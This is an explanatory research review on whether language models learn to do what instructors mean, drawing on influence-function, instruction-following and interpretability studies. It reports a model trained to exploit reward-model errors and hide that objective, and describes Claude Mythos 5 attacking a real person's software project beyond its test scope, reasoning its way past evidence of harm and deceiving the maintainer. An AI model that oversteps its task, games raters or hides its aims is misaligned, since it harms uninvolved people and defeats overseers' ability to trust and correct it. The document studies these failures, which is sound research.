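An influence score is a prediction that an answer would have become more likely if a certain text had counted for more in training. Grosse and colleagues mostly checked their scores by reading the top-ranked texts and judging whether they seemed relevant, which doesn't test the prediction. The story about a lonely ship's computer might rank highly because of its theme, or because of something that often accompanies it, such as dialogue between a person and a machine. Researchers can find out by changing the training data and retraining the model, which is practical for small models and short fine-tuning runs.

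### A sceptical test on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, on small datasets where they expected certain examples to matter most. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with harmless examples. Even when only 8% of the examples were harmful, the share of harmful requests Llama 2 complied with rose from almost none to about 90%. For each harmful answer, the researchers then checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was harmful.

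The table shows how often it was for Llama 2. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of estimating the curvature correction. The last column is for a simpler method that compares the model's internal states on the two texts without using gradients.

| Share of harmful examples | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
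| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, choosing at random would succeed 8% of the time, so two of the methods did much worse than chance. Influence scores also did poorly at matching sentences that express the same emotion and at telling apart several secret phrases that trigger harmful behaviour. They did well on arithmetic problems, finding an example of the same kind at least 94% of the time.

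Li and colleagues suggest three causes, including error in estimating the curvature. They argue that fine-tuned models have almost no curvature in most directions, so the correction does little more than divide every gradient by the same number. This argument is incomplete, because the few curved directions may be the important ones, but the rankings with and without the correction were similar. Another suggested cause is that fine-tuning may not reach the minimum that the formula assumes. The accuracy of the scores fluctuated during training.

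The most serious objection is that the size of a change in a model's weights does not necessarily predict how much its behaviour changes. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its weights by the same distance as fine-tuning it on harmful ones, 0.13, but its rate of harmful compliance changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless examples and 90.71 points with the harmful ones.

However, the effect of moving the weights depends on direction as well as distance, and the influence formula accounts for direction through the answer's gradient. For example, if an answer depends on only the first of two weights, moving that weight by 0.13 will change the answer, but moving the other by 0.13 will not. Part of the objection remains, because a small change in the log-probability of one answer may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in general.

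The tests also assume that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the answer, which favours any method that looks for similar texts. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On two of three datasets, the examples chosen by similarity of internal states produced better models.

Every experiment started from a finished chat model and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so none of these settings resembles pretraining. The tests with harmful examples and trigger phrases are closer to post-training, and their results call for caution in tracing what a model learned from instruction data. They also raise a concern about pretraining, because the scores got worse as the relevant examples became rarer, and relevant texts are usually a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

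### Removing a grammatical pattern from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores by pretraining pairs of small GPT-2-style models from the same starting weights. One model in each pair trained on a full corpus, and the other trained on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern. The corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

The researchers then tested both models on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used the pattern correctly. If only the full model preferred the correct sentence, they concluded that the preference came from the removed sentences. They could then check whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly in a sample of 5 million.

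For this they used a contrast between the correct sentence $s^+$ and the incorrect one $s^-$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-)$$

Suppose a training sentence about a boy who hurt a dog has an influence of 0.50 on "The boy hurt himself" and 0.48 on "The boy hurt herself". The contrast is only 0.02, because the words "boy" and "hurt" help both sentences almost equally. A sentence about a king who crowned himself might have influences of 0.20 and 0.05. Its contrast is 0.15, so it ranks higher, although it shares fewer words with the test sentence.

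The table gives the results for the largest corpus. The last column shows the best result of any influence method.

| Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, pattern removed | Top ten texts that contain the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
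| Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

The researchers compared three methods: plain gradient similarity, K-FAC (a slightly simpler form of EK-FAC) and TrackStar, which was used in the search of 160 billion tokens. K-FAC did best on all four patterns, and gradient similarity did worst overall. The curvature correction therefore helps in pretraining, although it did little in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

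They also tried BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the distinctive words they share with a query. It found sentences with the right pattern every time for "himself" and "herself", which is unsurprising because the two test sentences differ only in the reflexive. BM25 matched the best influence method on the word order of questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell by only three or four percentage points. This left 52 facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not when trained on the main corpus, and 261 when trained on Wikipedia. Even for these facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences in the main corpus mentioned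 both parts, and at most 26% in Wikipedia.

Many of the other top texts were still related to the test sentence. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Other texts look more like side effects of the method. For Wikipedia facts, K-FAC's top ten often included fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

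When a top text did contain the pattern, it usually contained the same word as the test sentence, which counts against abstraction in these small models. For reflexives and questions, fewer than 3% of such texts used a different word of the same type. The share was about 11% for sentences with "there", and about 30% for words like "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negative or a question. One might expect a model with a general rule for reflexives to draw on "themselves" when it learns to use "himself", but the scores show little sign of this.

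### Learning from sentences that lack the pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain their models without the related sentences, so the relevance of those sentences remained a plausible guess. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested such sentences directly. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

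For each pattern, the researchers used hand-written rules to find the sentences that contain it, called the direct evidence. They ranked all the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences, then excluded the direct evidence. They defined the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.

The measure of preference is a loss of the same form used to train a reward model, with the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences in place of the reward scores. Pairs on which the model is unsure count for more than pairs on which it clearly prefers the correct sentence. A pair has a weight of 0.5 when the two log-probabilities are equal, and about 0.02 when the correct sentence's log-probability is higher by 4.

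Dai and colleagues then trained 270 new models, each without one group of sentences, and tested them on pairs not used for the ranking. Some models lacked the indirect evidence, some lacked random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and some lacked the sentences that BM25 ranked highest. The table shows accuracy on four of the patterns, averaged over five sets of starting weights.

| Example of the pattern | Nothing removed | Random sentences removed | BM25 sentences removed | Indirect evidence removed |
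|---|---|---|---|---|
| "those horses", not "that horses" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", not "suffers" | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 patterns and all five sets of starting weights. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. The loss was largely limited to the pattern whose evidence was removed. Accuracy on a pattern fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own indirect evidence was removed, and by 0.3 points when another pattern's was. This is strong evidence that influence scores can identify texts that affect accuracy, at least as a group.

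Some of the drops are too large to be explained by lost knowledge alone. A model that knew nothing about a pattern should choose correctly about half the time, but accuracy on the last pattern in the table fell to 6.3%, so the models preferred the wrong sentence. The ranking selects training sentences that push the models towards the correct choice, and removing them leaves the ones that push towards the wrong choice. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for patterns the models had not learned well, the removal may only shift preferences tied to the templates that generated the test sentences.

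They also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence for the five patterns that had enough of them, and this did less harm than removing indirect evidence. The comparison is uneven because they picked the direct evidence at random but picked the indirect evidence for its influence. For some patterns, most of the direct evidence also stayed in the corpus.

The indirect evidence resembled the patterns more in grammatical structure than in words. In the 11 patterns where the comparison was possible, it met the rules' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Its word overlap with the test sentences was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences, and about half that of the BM25 group. For a test sentence about patients who "didn't investigate themselves", the indirect evidence included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The ESPN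 sentence lacks the relative clause that the rule requires, but its reflexive still has to agree with a subject several words earlier.

Some of the evidence counted as indirect was in fact direct. The rule for finding direct examples like "those horses" matched only nouns that appear in the test, so it labeled "those products" as indirect even though it follows the same pattern. The researchers did not check by hand how many direct examples their rules missed.

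Even so, these models had less than a tenth as many parameters as Grosse and colleagues' smallest model, whose most influential texts for the shutdown query shared little with the query except strings of words. The choice of query may explain part of the difference. Any text that helps predict the words of an answer raises a score based on the whole answer, while comparing two nearly identical sentences cancels most of that effect. A small model may therefore have learned some abstract structure that the usual influence score obscures.

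### Comparing small and large models

How far such results apply to larger models depends on whether training data affects models of different sizes in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten selections of data. Some selections came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and others from methods that choose useful texts. The researchers then measured each model's loss on six test sets.

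Data that helped small models usually helped large ones too. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the largest models, which used 175 times as much computation. On some tasks, the correlation held even when the small models answered no better than chance. It was weaker for the smallest models on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

This seems to conflict with Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related texts. If large models learned from entirely different kinds of text, a change of source should affect them differently. But the effect of a whole source can be the same in two models that learn from different texts within it, as an invented example shows:

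| Source | Text | Influence in the small model | Influence in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Shares a phrase with the answer | 4 | 0 |
| Encyclopedia | Shares a theme with the answer | 0 | 4 |
| Web forum | First post | 1 | 1 |
| Web forum | Second post | 1 | 1 |

The encyclopedia has a total influence of 4 in both models and the forum has 2, so both models benefit more from the encyclopedia. But the most influential text for the small model matches the answer's wording, while the one for the large model matches its theme. Khaddaj and colleagues measured effects like these totals, while Grosse and colleagues ranked individual texts.

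Khaddaj and colleagues compared the rankings of single training examples across model sizes, but only for image classifiers. The images ranked most helpful were largely the same across sizes, as were those ranked most harmful. Scores from models 1,000 times smaller predicted a large model's losses almost as well as the large model's own scores did, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. Both correlations are low, so better methods might reveal differences that these scores missed.

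For language models, the researchers used scores from smaller models to choose training texts for the largest one. The chosen texts worked better than random ones, and the benefit shrank only when the smaller model had used about a quarter of the computation. This is some evidence that similar texts help models of different sizes, although the researchers again measured the combined effect of many texts.

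The retraining experiments also do not cover the model sizes at which the most influential texts changed from sharing words to sharing themes, because their largest language model was slightly smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied. Ruis and colleagues compared influence scores for single texts in larger models, but noise could explain the low correlation they found.

Later papers sometimes simplify what Grosse and colleagues found. Sindlinger and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that the signal depended on surface features rather than meaning, but in their discussion of limitations they cite the same study as evidence that influence functions find more abstract structure in larger models. Grosse and colleagues' own summary states that larger models "consistently generalize at a more abstract level than smaller models", though they also report a surprising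 sensitivity to word order. "Surface-driven" fairly describes many results for the 810-million-parameter model and the effect of reversing a sentence, but not the study as a whole.

Sindlinger and colleagues' results weakly support the claim about scale. For reflexives, the most influential texts for models trained on more data included fewer direct examples and more related structures. This is consistent with growing abstraction, but the method could also have become less accurate. None of these studies removed influential texts and retrained a model anywhere near 52 billion parameters, so the most striking examples of abstract generalisation have not been checked this way.

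### Measuring influence on a concept

Influence on a whole answer mixes the part that interests a researcher with everything else in it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer's log-probability in the influence formula with the strength of a concept inside the model:

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a_\ell(x)$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$ on text $x$, and $v$ is a direction that represents a concept, such as sycophancy or a general "evil" trait. The score estimates how much a training example strengthens that concept.

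One test answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers grouped influential training examples by the features they activated in a language model. The leading features for ordinary influence included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those for concept influence included oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

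Kowal and colleagues then tested the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in arithmetic. Training on such narrow faults can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the models' answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

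Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the evil trait in Qwen. Training on only the 10 to 20% of examples with the highest influence scores could make the trait stronger than training on the full dataset did. For the insecure code data, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples. Concept influence consistently worked better than ordinary influence for this trait.

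These results are more encouraging than Li and colleagues' tests of similar-sized models. But half of each dataset was faulty, the same proportion at which Li and colleagues' influence methods worked well, so the experiments do not establish how the scores perform when the important examples are rare.

The retraining experiments help explain why similarity of internal states did so well in the earlier tests. Similarity works when training examples resemble the behaviour they help to cause. Kowal and colleagues tried a comparable shortcut, which measures how strongly each training example already activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence, and often worked well. But it sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, which help to cause evil behaviour without resembling it. Gradients are more useful in such cases.

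Choosing the concept in advance makes an influence ranking weaker evidence of abstraction. Grosse and colleagues found stories about survival among the top texts for the shutdown query without searching for that theme. A ranking by influence on "evil" is designed to find texts related to evil, so it cannot by itself show that the model generalised through that concept. The retraining results are better evidence because they show that the examples changed how the model answered unrelated questions.

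Kowal and colleagues also applied the methods to ordinary instruction data. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. This raised its score on a test of instruction-following in long conversations from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut ranked as safest, the model still scored 67 on instruction-following, but its evil score was 0.8.

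The small number of examples needed fits the view that fine-tuning mainly connects abilities the base model already has. But the experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it did not trace the effects of the rankings used in preference training, where a model could learn to seek a labeller's approval.

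## Tests in which understanding and behaviour come apart

If a task representation were enough for claim 4, a model that represented a request would also act on it. One way to test this is to give the model a request that conflicts with something else, such as a habit from training or a hidden objective, and see which determines what the model does.

### Instructions that go against habit

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave language models familiar tasks with unusual instructions. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. The researchers also presented every item with the usual instruction to check that the models could do the task.

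They tested five post-trained Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on nine datasets, and worded each instruction in three ways. Their main measure is a failure rate:

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat y^{\,\text{unusual}} = y \mid \hat y^{\,\text{usual}} = y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, and the two $\hat y$ terms are the model's answers under the usual and the unusual instruction. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked normally. If it still chooses the correct option for 60 of those 80 when told to choose a wrong one, its failure rate is 75%.

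Restricting the test to items the model can solve substantially changes how often it appears to disobey. The largest model judged the sentiment of one set of informal posts and comments correctly 90% of the time. When told to give the opposite sentiment, it still gave the true one for 10% of the texts. About three quarters of these were texts it had misjudged under the original instruction, so reversing its judgement produced the true label by accident. Among the texts it had judged correctly, it failed to give the opposite only 2.7% of the time.

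The table shows the failure rates for four of the datasets, averaged over the three wordings.

| Parameters | Reading questions | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

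The smallest model could classify financial news, with 93% accuracy under the usual instruction. When asked to reverse its answer, it failed 98% of the time, so it must have carried on with the usual task. If the request had led it to pick labels at random, it would have failed half the time.

The arithmetic figures for the small models mean little. The 2-billion-parameter model solved about 6% of the 180 MultiArith problems when asked normally, so its failure rate is based on about 11 problems. The rise in the failure rate at 27 billion parameters is more reliable, because that model solved 97% of the problems. It then returned the original answer instead of its double in nearly a fifth of those cases.

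The failure rate also varied greatly with the wording of the instruction, which the averages don't show. For the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news, the failure rate had a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings, so the model must have failed at least 84% of the time with one wording and at most 7% with another. All three wordings asked for the same thing. One was "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment", and another told the model to identify the correct label and output the incorrect one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' probe could identify a task almost perfectly from paraphrases of its instruction, but a model that recognises paraphrases may still follow only some of them.

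The small models' high failure rates count against the idea that they represent these instructions and act on them. Farajidizaji and Raina measured only outputs, so their study does not distinguish between two explanations. A small model may never form a state that represents "give the opposite sentiment", or it may form one that is too weak to override the state for ordinary classification. The second explanation is plausible because Davidson and colleagues obtained working function vectors from written instructions in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. However, they tested the vectors mainly on bare queries, where no established task conflicted with the instructed one. Extracting a vector from the unusual instruction and adding it at greater strength would help to separate the explanations, because failures would become rare only if the model already had the representation.

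The small models' behaviour also fits the explanation that training taught them only to give the correct answers it usually rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model has learned more than that, at least for requests this explicit.

These are small models by current standards, and Farajidizaji and Raina switched off their ability to reason before answering. For multiple choice and sentiment, they read the answer from the scores of the first token, so the model could not work out the correct option and then avoid it. Larger models that can reason would probably fail less often on instructions this simple, although the MultiArith result shows that larger models do not always do better. Farajidizaji and Raina also cite earlier studies in which even large models sometimes ignored simple instructions to alter an answer, and in which models that were better at mathematical reasoning did not necessarily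 follow a user's constraints better.

### What "not" applies to

One of the unusual instructions was to find the correct option, followed by "Do not select that option." To follow it, a model has to work out what the "not" applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested this ability directly in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, then looked for function vectors and task vectors that represent it.

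Researchers studied systematicity, an idea from cognitive science, in language models. A person who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat", because both sentences combine the same parts in the same way. A model might pass tests of such sentences without having this structure internally, so the researchers examined behaviour and representations separately.

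The researchers gave two models, GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, ten examples of each task and no written instruction. In the first task, the model had to find the negation word in a sentence from a review. In the second, the researchers marked that word and asked for its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The model had to give the scope in one of four formats. The table compares the models with simple baselines meant to check for shortcuts.

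| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token as inside (1) or outside (0) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

The results depended heavily on the answer format, although a model with a general grasp of negation scope should be able to express it in several ways. Some formats are harder for reasons unrelated to negation. Marking every token with a number, for example, requires careful counting. But Qwen3-4B gave the last word of the scope correctly less than half as often as it copied out the whole scope correctly, even though a model that can copy the whole scope should find giving the last word easy. Only Qwen3-4B clearly beat a baseline, and only in two formats.

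Yanaka and Yamamoto then took vectors from prompts with examples and inserted them into prompts without any. They kept only the sentences that a model had handled correctly with ten examples, so a perfect vector would score 100%. With the best vectors, accuracy at finding the negation word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy at finding the scope ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the model, format and kind of vector.

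A vector for "copy the negative word" could explain the good result for the negation word without representing what negation means, because the sentences contained only "not", "no" or "n't". The poor result for scope is also hard to interpret. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several tokens may be difficult to trigger, or that the models may not learn the concept of scope from examples. Long answers cannot be the whole problem, because steering also worked poorly when GPT-J had to give just the last word.

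Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope, possibly because a task vector overwrites what earlier layers computed, while a function vector only adds to it.

On the sentences that Yanaka and Yamamoto kept, the models found the scope every time when given examples, but no single vector reliably made them do it. This gap is the opposite of the one in the instruction-conflict study, because judging the models by their vectors would have underestimated what they could do. The computation is probably spread over several positions or steps, as Li, Campbell and colleagues found for counting and for tasks with several parts.

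Scope matters whenever an instruction contains a prohibition. "Summarise the letter but do not name the sender" forbids naming the sender, not summarising the letter. Stolfo and colleagues' vectors for avoiding a word represented the word but not the instruction to avoid it. The negation study is consistent with this, although its models were small and learned their tasks from examples. These results suggest that vectors poorly represent the part of an instruction that says what not to do, but they do not show that frontier models misread such requests.

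### A model trained to exploit its raters

In the instruction-conflict study, researchers can only infer which habit competes with the request. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) knew exactly what competed with the request because they had trained it into the model.

They first taught a language model what supposedly earns a high score by continuing its training on synthetic documents that described systematic errors in how reward models score answers. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate does not belong in the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and left the others out of this training. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

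The model then exploited errors that the second step had never rewarded it for exploiting. Separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, could not explain this, because the new behaviours resembled the trained ones only in that the documents described them all as things reward models score highly. The model had apparently learned something closer to "do what reward models score highly" and combined it with what it had read.

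The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them how it had been trained. Three succeeded, while the fourth could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The successful methods included searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features much as the transcoder did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model put chocolate in a recipe where it did not belong, some of the active features also responded to text about biases in reward models. An active feature does not prove that the answer depended on it, so the features are best interpreted together with the behaviour. Both point to a common theme behind actions that look unrelated.

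If a user asks for a soup recipe and gets one with chocolate in it, the model must have recognised the task, since it wrote a recipe. Someone who knew only how the model represented that task would have predicted a recipe but not the chocolate. To predict the chocolate, they would also need to find its representation of what raters reward and know that the model acts on it.

The experiment therefore weakens the contrast between understanding instructions abstractly and learning surface patterns that earn approval. "What the raters reward" can also be an abstract idea that extends to cases training never covered. Evidence that a model generalises by meaning does not show whether it is relying on what the user means or on what the raters reward.

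This case is still artificial. Ordinary preference training does not include documents that list the raters' mistakes, and the researchers deliberately rewarded the model for exploiting those mistakes. The result shows that a model can acquire such an objective, but not how often ordinary training produces one. If the documents trained the model to predict that AI assistants behave this way, its behaviour could also be partly imitation, much as Grosse and colleagues suggested for the assistant that objected to being shut down.

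### When a model's answers and actions disagree

The most recent evidence comes from a model far more capable than those in the instruction-conflict and negation studies. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released the month before. The model was supposed to work against a simulated network, but in one run it instead attacked the software project of a real person unconnected to the test.

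Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the actions caused no real-world harm.

During the original run, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. The model worked from a summary of its earlier progress, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test.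 They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, either attempting a further harmful action or preparing for one.

The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they found concerning, but the instruction had far more effect than the facts did. Someone who sets a hacking exercise on a simulated network does not want the model to attack an uninvolved stranger, and should not have to say so. A model that aimed at what its instructors meant would have stopped once it had good evidence that the person was real, but Mythos 5 mostly stopped only when it was explicitly told not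 to attack.

A researcher could have predicted that the model would keep looking for a way in from an internal representation of the task, since the task was to find one. The researcher could also have predicted the model's answers to the questions from a representation of the harm, but neither representation would have shown which of the two would control the model's actions.

Like a probe result, Mythos 5's answer to the question about harm shows that it could reach the right conclusion from the information it had, but not that it did so while working on the task. The question itself also raises the subject of harm. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11 to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the gap between understanding and behaviour may therefore come from models not considering harm at all.

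Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same comparison on other recent models. Six of the seven they compared, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. But the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three Anthropic models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap, and the others showed little or none. A model may thus say that the attack would harm a real person and still be unsure whether the maintainer is real.

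When Mythos 5 did claim that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited as evidence a file that real developers commonly write for AI coding assistants. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, though 2026 was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

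They call this motivated reasoning, and suggest that training may have favoured models that reason towards whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. This resembles the planted objective in Marks and colleagues' model, because in both cases training would have rewarded something other than what people wanted, but here nobody knows the objective in advance. The researchers had no access to details of the training and describe their evidence for this cause as relatively indirect. They also suggest that alignment training generalises better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

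Anthropic called the model's attempt to deceive the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's earlier assessment of four other incidents had reached a similar conclusion about biased reasoning. Anthropic explains that the evaluators in those cases had wrongly told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, so the model had a reason to think its targets were not real. The information added in AISI's reruns indicated the opposite.

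Newer Anthropic models did better, and Opus 5.5 never attacked in the reruns. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues could not settle this. In a wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an attack in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often.

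The same evaluation shows that a good outcome can reveal little about its cause. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever attempted the last stage. The reasons in Opus 5.5's written reasoning were mostly harm or the limits of the task, whereas those in GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. If these explanations are accurate, GPT-5.5 might have gone further in an easier attack. However, written reasoning can misrepresent what drives a model's behaviour, and the researchers had no independent way to check it.

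## Whether these findings show learned intent

No experiment has directly established claim 4, that a trained model aims at what its instructor means. The argument for it combines the findings about representations with assumptions about training. In this argument, a policy is a general rule for choosing responses.

1. Pretraining gives a model a concept of what a speaker means.
2. Fine-tuning mostly reuses concepts that the model already has.
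3. A policy of following the speaker's meaning fits the training signal well.
4. No other policy that fits as well is as easy to reach from the pretrained model.

The conclusion is that the trained model aims at the speaker's meaning.

Most of the evidence concerns premise 1. Function vectors, concepts shared between languages and influence functions suggest that base models represent tasks and ideas partly by meaning. But a task is only part of what a speaker means. For example, "Translate this into French" names a task, but the person with the leaking roof also needs "gutter" translated as the word for a roof gutter. None of these studies isolated a representation of what the speaker wants, as distinct from the task the words describe.

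Comparisons of base and post-trained models support premise 2, at least for simple instructions. Premise 3 depends on the ratings, so studies of a model's internal states can't test it. The premise is plausible for ordinary requests because InstructGPT's labellers had to work out what each person wanted, although they sometimes guessed wrong.

Premise 4 has no direct evidence. It compares two policies by how easily training can reach them, and none of the experiments measured this.

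### Two policies that need the same representation

A model that does what people mean and a model that does what raters would approve of both have to recognise the task. Finding a representation of the task therefore cannot show which of these a model does.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines the same problem in a model that answers questions. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. The AI then carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to human judges. But a plan could interfere with the camera so that the video shows a diamond that is no longer there.

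To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have registered the interference somewhere in its internal state. The researchers therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
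- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as its answer.

When the video fools people, the direct translator says that the diamond is gone and the human simulator says that it is safe.

If people label some of the training cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. The same thing can happen in preference training. Suppose that labellers make 1,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. In 20 of them, the person wanted the gutter on a roof, but labellers who know little French prefer *caniveau*. Consider two possible reward models, one that scores answers by what the person meant and one that scores them by what labellers approve. Each puts the answer it favours ahead by 4 points. With the loss that InstructGPT's developers used, a comparison costs

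$$-\log \sigma(4) \approx 0.018 \quad \text{or} \quad -\log \sigma(-4) \approx 4.018$$

The lower cost applies when the reward model agrees with the labeller, and the higher one when it disagrees. The totals are

$$\text{meaning: } 980 \times 0.018 + 20 \times 4.018 \approx 98, \qquad \text{approval: } 1{,}000 \times 0.018 \approx 18$$

The reward model that tracks approval has a lower loss, and training with it leads the language model to write *caniveau*. Both reward models have to identify the task as translation into French, so a function vector for translation would look the same whichever one was used.

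The problem can arise even when the labels contain no errors, which is what Christiano and colleagues mostly assume. The two reporters then fit the data equally well, and which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn.

### Is approval harder to learn than meaning?

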